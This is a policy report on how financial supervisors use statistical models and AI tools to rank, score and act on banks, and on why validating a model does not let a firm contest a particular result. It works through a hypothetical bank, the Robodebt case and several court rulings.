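# Contesting model outputs in supervisory decisions

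## How models enter the decisions of financial supervisors

A financial supervisor is a public authority that examines banks, insurers and other financial companies and can impose requirements or penalties on them. Examples include the European Central Bank (ECB), the Federal Reserve in the United States and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in the United Kingdom. Their staff read the accounts and risk reports that firms must submit, visit the firms, and write up the problems they find. Powers differ from country to country, but a supervisor can typically order a bank to repair its controls, hold more capital (shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything), stop paying dividends or give up a line of business. It can also fine the bank or, as a last resort, take away its licence.

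Financial supervisors increasingly use their own software, known as suptech, in their work. Some of it only collects and checks data, but some consists of statistical models and, more recently, AI that writes text. A model output, meaning a score, flag, estimate or text from such a system, can be wrong about one firm even if the model does well on average. Somebody then has to be able to dispute it. This report examines who can do so, before whom and with what effect. It also tests the claim that an authority weakens its own accountability if it checks its models but provides no way to dispute their results.

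### One bank, five points of entry

Suppose a mid-sized lender, Larkfield Bank, buys a portfolio of mortgages from a competitor. Its loan book grows by 30 per cent within weeks, although it has not loosened its lending standards. The supervisor's models receive the growth figure but no information about the purchase.

Supervisors first use models to choose whom to examine. Larkfield's supervisor oversees 200 banks and has enough staff for 20 thorough examinations a year. A model ranks all 200 by likelihood of trouble, and the growth figure moves Larkfield from about 60th place to 17th, so it is examined. The ECB's closest real tool is Delphi, which ECB slides describe as a platform that combines market-based risk indicators with information from the news. The consultancy iason says Delphi is meant to detect risks early and lists social media as another of its sources. The FCA has a different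 selection problem, which is to pick suspicious trades out of a mass of ordinary ones. Resch writes in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, an opinion article in American Banker, that the FCA uses agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal through several steps with little human direction) to detect market abuse.

Next the supervisor scores the bank's risk, here from 1 (sound) to 4 (in danger). Say that the examiners' own judgement counts for 70 per cent and a model's estimate for 30. The examiners put Larkfield at 2.4 and the model puts it at 3.4:

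0.7 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 3.4 = 2.7

The supervisor rounds this to 3, which means closer and more expensive supervision. If the model's score had matched the examiners', the result would have been 2.4, and Larkfield would have scored 2.

Supervisors at the ECB use a tool called Athena to inform this sort of judgement. The ECB's *Suptech* (2023) describes it as a web-based platform for finding, extracting and comparing information. ECB staff told Central Banking, for its *Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, that officials use Athena to identify outliers, follow a bank over time and look up the findings and measures already raised against it. Its builders trained the language models on text that people had labelled by type of risk. One of the team's leads said that the models "make suggestions and predictions" and that expert judgement would remain essential.

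A third model estimates how much capital Larkfield needs by projecting its losses in a severe recession. The best-known example of such an exercise is the Federal Reserve's stress test of large US banks. The model assumes that the high growth rate will continue, so it projects a loss of €300 million. A model that accounted for the purchase would have projected €200 million. Larkfield has €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets at a higher share of their value than safe ones. The extra €100 million of losses therefore raises Larkfield's estimated capital need by one percentage point.

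Next, a language model drafts the finding from the examiners' notes. The draft includes the claim that Larkfield's lending "has outpaced its credit controls". The examiner edits the wording but keeps the claim. Medusa fits roughly at this stage. iason calls it a tool for managing supervisory findings, and the ECB slides list an AI application, probably the same one, that checks reports on banks' internal models for consistency. *AI Principles*, ecbwatch's commentary on a speech by the ECB's Machado, names Delphi and Medusa among the tools that European supervisors now use.

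The last step is choosing a measure. A system might search for how the supervisor responded to similar findings at other banks and propose a cap on new lending, which a committee then adopts. Nothing in the ECB's descriptions suggests that Athena goes this far, though a tool that retrieves past measures on request is close to one that proposes new ones.

### How advice settles the outcome

World Bank staff, writing in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, report a consensus among authorities in emerging and developing economies that AI should support supervisory judgement, and that supervisors must keep final authority over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain them. At Larkfield, a person approved every step, in keeping with that view, but the model outputs still determined the decision.

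The models influenced decisions partly through cut-offs. Larkfield was on a list limited to 20 banks, but no examiner had compared it with the bank in 21st place and found it more worrying. The score also had a cut-off. With the examiners at 2.4, any model estimate above about 2.73 raises the total above 2.5 and into the next category, so an input with a weight of 30 per cent decided the result. A small weight is therefore reassuring only when a firm's score is far from a boundary.

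Supervisors also rely on models partly out of habit. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a research partnership on access to finance, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Authorities have good reasons to promote the tools to their staff, and they do. According to an ECB speech, 45 "suptech champions" at 17 national authorities had reached more than 1,000 supervisors. An examiner may have to justify setting an output aside to colleagues, but usually doesn't have to explain accepting one.

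The steps also depend on each other. The person who drafts the finding already knows that the bank ranked high and scored 3. The committee then sees a finding, a score and a capital estimate that all support the same conclusion, but all three rely on the same growth figure. If five people instead each had an independent one-in-three chance of noticing the mortgage purchase, the error would get past all of them only about 13 per cent of the time (two-thirds to the fifth power).

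Sometimes a model's output changes a firm's behaviour before the supervisor makes a decision. CGAP cites research by Degryse and colleagues (2025) on the Central Bank of Brazil, whose supervisory technology (suptech) revealed inconsistencies in how banks reported risk. The banks responded by tightening credit to less creditworthy firms, and those borrowers did worse, although the supervisor had not required any change in risk-taking.

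So the word "advisory" is a poor guide to an output's effect. It is more useful to ask whether the finding or decision would probably have been different without the output. If so, this report calls it a model-driven conclusion, regardless of who signed it.

### How many supervisors use AI, and under what rules

Published adoption figures look contradictory. Most come from two Cambridge surveys. The Centre for Alternative Finance ran one from October 2025 to January 2026. The Cambridge SupTech Lab and the firm Digital Transformation Solutions produced the other, the State of SupTech Report 2025. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* reports a third, smaller survey.

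| Survey | What counts as use | Authorities asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | AI in the authority, piloting or beyond | 130 | 52% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | AI in the authority, exploring or beyond | 130 | 92% |
| State of SupTech 2025, in Resch | AI at supervisory agencies, exploring or beyond | Total not given | 67% |
| State of SupTech 2025, in CGAP | Any live suptech tool, with or without AI | Total not given | 197 authorities in 140 countries |
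| Central Banking | Any suptech tool | 33 | 64% |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what counts as using AI. "Exploring" AI may mean little more than having a working group, and 52 of the 130 authorities in the first survey were at that stage. Only 25 had gone beyond pilots. But definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the two Cambridge surveys still differ, at 92 and 67 per cent, when both figures include "exploring".

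The rest probably comes from scope and from who chose to answer. The Centre for Alternative Finance asked about AI across the whole authority, including licensing, rule-writing and general operations, and it warns that voluntary participation may have skewed the sample. Its figures for particular tasks are much lower. For supervision and inspection processes, 26 of 108 authorities were piloting or using AI, including only five that had fully deployed it. For prudential risk, meaning solvency and liquidity, 15 of 89 were doing so. Market surveillance had the highest share, at 23 of 74. World Bank staff describe the same split in emerging and developing economies, where employees widely use generative AI for drafting and summaries but few authorities use AI for core supervision.

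The count of 197 authorities covers suptech of every kind and probably combines several years of answers. The Cambridge SupTech Lab drew its 2024 edition from 228 authorities over three years, of which 139 took part in 2024. CGAP puts the 2025 respondents from emerging and developing economies alone at 120. The summary of CGAP's brief reports that 85 per cent of authorities in advanced economies and 53 per cent in emerging ones use "AI-powered" suptech, but the main text gives the same two figures for suptech in general. The main text is more believable, since CGAP also reports that 30 per cent of those 120 authorities were piloting AI tools or deploying them on a limited basis.

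Estimates vary even more for agentic AI. S&P Global reports that a handful of supervisors are testing low-risk applications, while the Centre for Alternative Finance's survey found 28 per cent at the pilot stage or beyond. These are self-assessments of a loosely defined technology, so the 28 per cent should carry less weight than the task-by-task counts.

Financial authorities have adopted AI tools faster than rules to govern them, judging by the State of SupTech figures that Resch reports. About 37 per cent of authorities have no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision, and 3 per cent have written one specifically for suptech. Six per cent carry out regular ethical audits, and only 5 per cent publish transparency reports on how AI affects their supervisory decisions. Twelve per cent require training in ethical AI principles for the people who build and use the systems.

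Resch is arguing a case, and the percentages depend on who was asked. If the survey put these questions to every respondent, the results include the third of authorities that are not exploring AI and have little reason to audit it. Those authorities could make up most of the 37 per cent. The figures for auditing and compulsory training change less. Even if all the authorities that audit AI or require training are among the 67 per cent that at least explore it, only about 9 per cent of that group audit it and about 18 per cent have compulsory training. The FCA, one of the exceptions Resch names, has an ethics framework that requires an independent evaluation of every use case before deployment.

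### Checking a model and disputing a result

Frameworks, audits and training all apply to the model or to the people who work with it. These percentages don't measure how many authorities would let Larkfield, or one of its examiners, dispute the score of 3. Four terms help to distinguish such controls from the ability to dispute a score.

Validation means testing whether a model performs as expected for its intended use. Larkfield's supervisor might run its ranking model on ten years of old data and count how many of the banks that later got into trouble the model would have ranked in the top 20. A high count would be useful evidence, but it would not establish that the model was right about Larkfield.

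Effective challenge is critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. For example, a credit specialist from another department might ask why the model treats purchased loans as new lending, and the team that owns the model would have to correct the error. All three conditions matter. If the specialist lacked standing, the team could ignore the criticism.

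Contestation is narrower and means disputing a particular model-driven conclusion before someone who must answer and can change it. For example, Larkfield contests its score when it sends in the contract for the mortgage purchase and an official with power over the score has to reply and can lower it. Much existing dissatisfaction does not qualify. The ecbwatch commentary mentions that banks complain privately about mistakes and glitchy interfaces in supervisors' IT projects, but nobody has to answer those complaints.

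A decision-maker is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A court holds a supervisor to account when it makes the supervisor defend a lending cap, finds the reasons inadequate and annuls the cap. Even a thorough internal test report does not do this by itself.

Both the supervisor's staff and the supervised firm may want to contest a model-driven conclusion. Staff can object internally, often before the decision is made, by recording an override, which is a decision to depart from the model's output. The firm usually objects after it has received a finding or an order, and may not know that a model was involved. At Larkfield, the examiner can look up the model's output of 3.4 but may never have heard of the mortgage purchase, while the bank knows all about the purchase but has never seen the output.

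## Why validating a model does not settle a disputed result

If Larkfield disputes its score of 3, the supervisor's easiest reply is that the model has passed validation. That would tell the bank that competent people tested the model and thought it good enough to use. But Larkfield's complaint concerns a mortgage purchase on which the model had no data. Whether passing validation answers that complaint depends on what validators examine.

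### What validators check

American guidance for banks gives a standard account of model validation. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring.

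Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, including the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the tests that the developers ran. With Larkfield's ranking model, they might ask why fast loan growth should count as a warning sign. The developers could reasonably answer that banks often grow fast by lending to people whom other banks have turned down.

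Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. One method is back-testing, for example by running the ranking model on ten years of old data. If the errors persistently exceed thresholds the organisation has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, because products, clients, data and markets change. If mortgage lenders started selling each other portfolios in large numbers, good monitoring would detect that loan growth no longer meant what it did in the data the developers used to build the model.

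A validator never has to decide whether one firm's result is right. Outlier analysis, which the agencies mention as a form of outcomes analysis, comes closest because it can involve looking at unusual cases one by one. But the validator studies those cases to learn about the model. Even if Larkfield's file were one of them, nobody would have to tell the bank or change its score.

The agencies also expect effective challenge throughout a model's life. Their 2026 text lists expertise, independence and standing as the three conditions for such challenge. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the predecessor known as SR 11-7, instead listed incentives, competence and influence. It added that validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes.

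The new text is looser on that point. The quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) calls this a notable shift. The new text drops the detailed passages on separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. It also drops the discussion of override analysis, which looks at how often users depart from a model's result and whether they were right to. A supervisor that borrowed the 2026 text for its own models would get the three conditions but little guidance on how to meet them.

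It would have to borrow the text, because the guidance covers banks' models and not those of the agencies that wrote it. The guidance is not binding even on banks, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Other countries offer few alternatives. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, found that only a few national authorities have issued specific guidance on model risk. That guidance also covers financial institutions' models, and its drafters may not have had advanced AI in mind.

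The American definition of a model is also narrow. It covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, but not simple arithmetic or software that follows fixed rules. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a future request for information on how banks use those systems.

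If Larkfield's supervisor adopted this definition, its validators would test the ranking model, the model behind the estimate of 3.4 and the recession projection. They would skip the weighted sum that produced 2.7, the rounding that turned it into a 3 and the language model that drafted the finding.

The agencies warn that material risk can remain after rigorous testing, and that even a sound model with accurate outputs becomes risky if people misuse it.

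### Sixty-seven flags

A model can do well in validation tests and still be wrong about most of the firms it flags. Suppose a supervisor oversees 1,000 firms, of which 20 are seriously weak, and its model flags 90 per cent of the weak firms and 5 per cent of the sound ones. The model will then flag 18 weak firms and 49 sound ones.

| | Weak firms | Sound firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
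| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged firms (27 per cent) are weak, because weak firms are rare. The model flags 90 per cent of the 20 weak firms, which is 18, and 5 per cent of the 980 other firms, which is 49.

Validators could justifiably pass this model, because it is very good at showing supervisors where to look. It finds 18 of the 20 weak firms, and a flagged firm is about 13 times as likely to be weak as one picked at random. If the supervisor sent its examiners to 67 random firms, they would find one or two weak ones.

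Testing may even hide the problem. Because weak firms are rare, validators might build a test sample with equal numbers of each kind, say 200 weak firms and 200 sound ones. With the same error rates as before, the model would flag 180 weak firms and 10 sound ones, so about 95 per cent of its flags would be right. Monitoring would not reveal the problem either, because about 49 wrong flags are expected at an error rate of 5 per cent and would count as normal performance.

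The strength of the 49 sound firms' objection depends on what the supervisor does with a flag. If a flag only leads to an examination, "we are probably sound" is a weak objection, because the examination is how the supervisor finds out whether the firm is sound. If the flag raises the firm's score or supports a finding of weakness, the firm can fairly reply that, on this evidence, it is more likely to be sound than weak.

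The firm may also have evidence that the model lacked. Suppose that 20 of the 49 sound firms with flags grew by buying a loan portfolio, as Larkfield did, but only one of the 18 weak firms with flags did. A flagged firm that produces a purchase contract then has about a 5 per cent chance of being weak (1 in 21). For the 46 flagged firms without a contract, the chance rises to 37 per cent (17 in 46). The contract therefore helps the supervisor as well as the firm. It can't prove on its own that a firm is sound, since one of the 21 firms with a contract is weak. A firm will also only think of sending the contract if it knows that growth caused the flag.

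The supervisor should add a data field for purchased loans, but some other circumstance will then be missing. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz gave a general reason for this in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), which concerns models of natural systems such as groundwater flow. These systems are open, meaning that nobody can know all the inputs, and several models may fit the same observations, sometimes because two errors cancel out. A good match between prediction and observation therefore supports a model to some degree but never proves it true. They objected to the word "validation" because it implies such proof.

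Their argument applies to some financial models more than others. A supervisor that scores hundreds of firms every year can count its model's mistakes, and the resulting error rates are real knowledge even if the model is not "true". Geologists who predict the state of a waste site thousands of years ahead have no such record. Projections of bank losses in a severe recession are closer to the geologists' predictions, because severe recessions are rare and no two are alike. But even well-measured error rates describe a group of firms and do not show which of the 67 firms are the 18.

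### The argument from accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens uses the term "forum" for the body a decision-maker must answer to, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an appeals body.

Validation creates a forum of sorts inside the authority. The developers explain their model, the validators question them, and a model that fails has to change. But the conduct under examination is the building of the model. The committee that capped Larkfield's lending takes no part. The argument that validation leaves a gap can be put in four steps:

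1. Validation judges a model by its performance over many cases.
2. A supervisory decision binds one firm, and facts about that firm determine whether it is right.
3. An authority is accountable for a decision only if someone can question that decision, judge it and impose consequences.
4. So an authority that validates its models, and does nothing else, is not accountable for the decisions it reaches with them.

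The same reasoning applies to people. Supervisors train and test their examiners, and a good examiner may be right far more often than any model. Even so, if a bank disputed a finding, no one would respond by citing the examiner's exam results. The argument therefore doesn't assume that models are worse than people.

One could reject the third step because "accountable" is often used simply to praise officials for being careful and open, and testing models thoroughly makes a supervisor more accountable in that sense. Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. But a supervisor can be careful and open and still leave Larkfield with nobody to send its contract to.

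The words "and does nothing else" also matter, because a bank can usually challenge a formal order in court or before an appeals body, whatever software helped to produce it. The gap arises when that review does not cover the model's contribution. A score may have costly effects without being a formal decision, or the reviewers may see the order but not the output behind it.

Even with those repairs, the argument establishes only a gap. Whether validation also weakens accountability depends on how officials behave. It would if they used a successful validation to dismiss objections, or if a tested model replaced a judgement that an examiner previously wrote down and defended.

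Courts have had to decide, mostly in disputes over environmental rules, how much a model can prove about a particular case. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v EPA* (1983), a US federal appeals court held that an agency must explain a model's assumptions and methodology and, if someone challenges the methodology, defend it fully. The same court's later decision in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v EPA* (1994) resembles Larkfield's situation. The Environmental Protection Agency had used a general model of how pollutants spread through air to class an industrial chemical as high-risk. Manufacturers objected that the chemical does not behave in air as the model assumed.

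The court accepted that an agency need not justify a general model again for every substance, even if the fit is imperfect. But it ruled for the manufacturers because it saw no rational relationship between the model and what was known about this chemical. The judges reasoned that the more rigidly an agency applies a model, the more closely a court should examine the agency's response to detailed evidence that the model fits poorly.

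Such rulings are a limited safeguard, because judges generally defer to agencies on technical questions and may accept an explanation that a specialist would have found flaws in. *Understanding Environmental Models in Their Legal and Regulatory Context* (Fisher, Pascual and Wagner, 2010) criticised lawyers and policymakers for largely overlooking models. It argued that lawyers should engage with a model critically, as a representation that reflects technical and institutional choices as well as value judgements. On that view, a judge can err either by treating a model's output as fact or by rejecting a model merely because it simplifies.

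### Robodebt: a correct calculation on an unlawful premise

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the method. The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported at the time. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why or owe a debt.

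Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in the first 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden earnings the whole time she was on benefits. The resulting debt is false even though the tax figure and the division are both correct.

The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia therefore declared debt decisions invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person had probably earned at a steady rate. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In June 2026 the court approved A$475 million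 in compensation, replacing the 2021 settlement but leaving the declaration in place.

An authority that used the American definition might never have tested the scheme, because dividing an annual income into fortnights is simple arithmetic. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's description of the automation as a set of business rules with no way to depart from them. Even if the authority had tested the scheme, checking that the software did what its designers intended would not have revealed the error.

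The scheme's measures of success would not have helped settle a disputed result either. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, an advocacy group's selection from the inquiry's report, the responsible officials measured success by completed reviews and money saved. In 2016 they told the minister that the scheme was a resounding success.

A proper review of conceptual soundness could have caught the error, if the reviewer knew benefits law as well as statistics. According to the same extracts, a pilot also showed that about 60 per cent of the planned interventions could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, because they relied on averaging. The officials in charge did not act on this. Robodebt is therefore evidence for the narrower point that a system can perform exactly as expected when the people in charge expect the wrong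 thing, not an example of good validation failing.

Robodebt also gives some support to the idea that relying on an automated result can weaken accountability. Before the scheme, compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and could demand information from employers before deciding that a debt existed. Under the scheme, the tax figure became the main evidence, and recipients had to disprove it for periods up to five years back. A whistleblower reported that staff were not allowed to check the automated result against evidence that a person or employer had already supplied. A calculation had replaced a judgement that an officer could have been asked to defend. But the scheme's design caused this change, which did not depend on anyone validating the calculation.

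The case also shows the limits of contestation. Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging in numerous cases. The government also had legal advice against averaging, but the scheme continued. *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, points out that the debt letters gave no basis for the debts, which made the debts very hard to challenge.

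The practice ended with Deanna Amato's case in the Federal Court. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the department had claimed A$2,754 from her, sent its letters to her old address and seized her tax refund before she knew of any debt. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had calculated her debt unlawfully and announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

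Amato's objection was much the same as the one that had already succeeded in the tribunal. Each tribunal ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could comply and carry on as before. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions. It also wanted officials to tell department heads about significant tribunal rulings, and it asked the government to consider a body to audit automated systems. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, judges that the reforms since then do more to protect individual rights than to remove the deeper causes of such failures.

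Financial supervisors could easily make the same mistake, even though banks have far more resources than most benefit claimants and supervisors do not usually collect debts by form letter. Suppose the law requires a bank to hold a minimum of liquid assets every day, and a supervisor sees that the bank's average over a 90-day quarter was below the minimum. The bank must have broken the rule on at least one day. If the supervisor fined it for 90 breaches, it would be repeating the Australian department's mistake.

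### Objections to the argument

Under the American guidance, the people who criticise a model must be able to get it changed, so validation already includes challenge. A complaint from Larkfield would mainly add the purchase contract, which no validator has. An examiner might find the purchase independently, but automation bias makes that less likely.

The defender is right about errors that affect many firms at once. A flagged firm sees only its own flag, so it can't tell that 48 other sound firms were also flagged, or that a slightly higher cut-off would have spared half of them. People with the whole data set can see both, and one good validator may prevent more wrong results than a year of appeals. An authority that opened an appeals office but neglected validation would hear the same complaint dozens of times.

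Hearing objections may also make supervision less fair between firms, because an official may favour the bank that argues better or has more friends. A model gives two banks with identical figures the same score, but identical figures can have different causes. Larkfield's loans grew by 30 per cent because it bought loans, and another bank's may have grown by 30 per cent because it stopped checking borrowers' incomes. Giving both the same score for growth treats their figures alike but ignores why their loans grew.

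Contesting results can still lead to unequal treatment. Of the 20 sound firms flagged after buying portfolios, perhaps five will complain. If the supervisor corrects only those five results, it creates an inequality among the 20 firms that the model did not. The remedy is to treat a successful objection as information about every firm in the same position.

Contestation also favours firms with money. A large bank can hire lawyers and its own modellers, while a credit union may have one compliance officer. If half of the 49 sound firms can afford to object, and reviewers accept 80 per cent of the objections that deserve to succeed, about 20 firms come off the list. Most of the 29 that remain are there because they could not afford to object. I know of no reason to think that abolishing formal challenges would fix this, since large banks would still have meetings with senior officials and small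 ones would not. A cheap, simple procedure might narrow the difference but would not remove it.

Weak firms have the most to gain from objecting. If all 67 flagged firms objected, and reviewers cleared 80 per cent of the sound ones but mistakenly cleared 20 per cent of the weak ones, about 24 flags would remain. Roughly 60 per cent of those would be correct, up from 27 per cent. However, three or four more weak firms would escape restrictions, in addition to the two that the model missed. A supervisor that fears one bank failure more than dozens of unnecessary restrictions could reasonably find that unacceptable. It could reduce the risk by continuing to monitor the firms it clears.

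Urgent cases are the hardest because a bank can lose its funding within days, and a hearing before the supervisor acts could give owners time to move assets or depositors a reason to run. This is a good reason to act first and hear the bank afterwards, but not to refuse a hearing altogether. It also has little bearing on annual scores or capital estimates, which supervisors prepare over months.

A later hearing is worth much less, though, if the measure is hard to reverse. A supervisor can lift a lending cap, but a bank that has lost its licence will have lost its customers by the time a court finds the supervisor was wrong. In such a case, a useful challenge has to come before the decision, and the supervisor's own staff may be the only people who can make it.

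## Deciding which uses of a model must be open to challenge

To answer Larkfield's objection, a supervisor has to know which of its models contributed to the decision and which official can change the result. Five systems contributed to the Larkfield decision, and an examiner who worked with one may not have known about the others. The supervisor therefore needs a list of every use of a model. For each use, the list should state which decision the model affects, which official is responsible for it, and who may challenge the result, on what grounds and when.

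### An inventory of uses

The list should have an entry for each use, because one model can serve several purposes. Larkfield's supervisor might at first use a ranking model only to pick banks for examination, and later use it to help set banks' fees. A wrongly ranked bank would then lose money as well as staff time. If the model has a single entry, its use in setting fees gets the same protection that was chosen for picking banks to examine.

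An entry for Larkfield's risk score might look like this:

- Use: the model's estimate makes up 30 per cent of the annual risk score.
- Decision affected: how closely the authority supervises the bank, and at what cost.
- Owner: the head of the department for mid-sized banks.
- Who may challenge: any examiner on the case, and the bank.
- Grounds: any of the five described below.
- When: examiners until the score is final; the bank within 30 days of receiving it, or later if new facts emerge.

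The owner is a department head because the team that built the model can explain its output of 3.4 but has no authority over the final score of 3.

American agencies already publish something similar. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires most federal agencies, including independent regulators, to list their uses of AI at least once a year and post a public version. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* describes 38 individual uses, 21 of them in the division that supervises banks. One model, in use since October 2023, sorts community banks into risk tiers and helps determine how intensively examiners look at each. Another, listed as a pilot with a start date of October 2019, sorts banks into high, moderate and low risk for review.

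The inventory has columns for each system's purpose, output, data and supplier, but none for the official responsible for the affected decision or for who may challenge the result. A community bank could learn from it that a tiering model exists and uses the bank's quarterly reports, but not whom to write to about its tier. The Federal Reserve was not entirely free to choose the columns, because the Office of Management and Budget issues the instructions for these inventories.

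Drafting tools are harder to find in an inventory. Agencies report routine uses in bulk, and the Federal Reserve includes generating first drafts among them, with between 1,001 and 5,000 licences or users. A language model that wrote "has outpaced its credit controls" in a finding would probably have no entry of its own. Like the American definition of a model, M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the weighted sum and the rounding would be missing too. An inventory meant to support challenges should include both drafting tools and rule-based software.

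The list of uses also has to be complete. According to the FDIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Compliance Plan*, each division vets its own entries, subject specialists review the answers, and the agency may audit IT platforms that include AI tools. Audits help because staff may not recognise an AI feature inside a program they have used for years. A supervisor could also take 20 recent findings and ask the examiners which model outputs they had seen before writing them.

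### Five grounds for a challenge

Suppose the supervisor gives banks a form for reporting errors in their data. Larkfield has no error to report, because its loan book did grow by 30 per cent.

Larkfield could have at least five different grounds for objecting:

1. The data are wrong. The supervisor's system counts the purchased mortgages twice and shows growth of 60 per cent.
2. The model does not suit this firm. It treats growth as a sign of lax lending, but Larkfield bought its new loans from a competitor.
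3. The model has a flaw. A programming error applies the fall in house prices twice, so the recession model overstates losses at every mortgage lender.
4. Somebody misuses a sound output. The ranking model rightly suggests that Larkfield deserves a look, but the committee cites the rank as evidence that the bank's credit controls are weak.
5. The legal or supervisory conclusion is wrong. Every number is right, but the law allows a lending cap only after a bank has failed to fix a problem, and nobody had asked Larkfield to fix anything.

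Only the first is clearly a data error. Broadening the term to include missing facts would also cover Larkfield's purchase contract, but there would still be no way to challenge the programming error, the misused rank or the unlawful cap. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites researchers who take this broader view, using "appeal" for correcting a decision based on faulty or incomplete data, and "recourse" for changing one's own inputs until the model gives a better answer. Recourse assumes that the model was right, so Larkfield would be advised to shrink its loan book. Lyons and colleagues regard contestability as broader than both appeal and recourse.

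In the earlier example, 20 sound firms were flagged after buying loan portfolios. On the narrow reading, a data channel would clear none of them if their growth figures were correct.

The people who run such a channel are also the wrong people to answer the other objections. A data team can remove a double count and rerun the model, but it can't decide that the model should not apply to Larkfield or tell a committee that its cap is unlawful. Those objections have to go to the owner of the decision, and a flaw in the model has to go to the model's developers as well, because it affects other banks.

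It makes sense to give data errors a faster process, because they are quick to check and leave little to argue about. Supervisors should still accept challenges on other grounds, even though inviting criticism of the model may attract every bank that dislikes its score. Nor should a bank have to name the right ground. Larkfield may see only that its projected losses are surprisingly high, which could result from a double count, the growth assumption or a programming error. An official with access to the model can work out which.

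Parking enforcement in Amsterdam shows that even a cheap procedure can handle more than one ground for challenge. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how cars with cameras read number plates and software checks them against a register of payments and permits. Before the city issues a fine, an inspector checks four photographs to see whether the software misread the plate and whether the driver was, for example, unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If the inspector is unsure, a colleague goes by scooter to check. A driver who is fined has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs.

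A misread plate is wrong data, and the van that stopped to unload is a case that the automatic check doesn't fit. The photographs are less useful to a driver who thinks the city had no right to charge for parking there. Alfrink and colleagues cite Henin and Le Métayer's distinction between explanations and justifications, which shows why. An explanation describes how a system reached its result, while a justification measures the result against a standard outside the system, such as the law. Somebody who wants to show that a decision was wrong needs both.

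### How much protection each use needs

Giving every output a full hearing would leave a supervisor little time to supervise, so it has to decide which uses deserve a fuller hearing than others. *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision*, by Azzutti and Batista, proposes ranking supervisors' AI systems by scope of application, type of data, autonomy and opacity, and banning those that users cannot meaningfully control or understand. These factors help predict how hard a result will be to explain, but they are less useful for predicting how it will affect the bank. For example, the rounding that turned 2.7 into 3 is transparent, but it made Larkfield's supervision more expensive.

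Lawyers would probably start with legal effect and ask whether the output leads to something binding, such as an order or a fine. This test is fairly easy to apply, but Larkfield's score might not count, because a score does not require anyone to do anything.

Severity does reflect how much the score harms the firm, but it is harder to measure. A €1 million penalty that barely affects a large bank could ruin a credit union, so the supervisor would have to compare the cost with the firm's income or capital.

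Whether a decision can be reversed matters mainly for when a challenge should be heard. A hearing after a fine can repair most of the damage because the supervisor can repay the money with interest, but a hearing after a measure becomes public cannot bring back depositors who have already left.

The remaining criterion is the model's weight in the decision, for which American texts set different thresholds. M-25-21 reserves its main safeguards for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asks them to disclose when a tool provided "a meaningful basis" for an action (*Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*, Recommendation 2024-5, 2024). A model with a weight of 30 per cent is surely a meaningful basis for Larkfield's score, but it may not be a principal one.

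The definition of a model-driven conclusion gives a more precise test, and Larkfield's 3 meets it because the score would have been 2 without the model. The test is less reliable if the examiners saw the model's 3.4 before they settled on 2.4, because seeing it may already have raised their own score.

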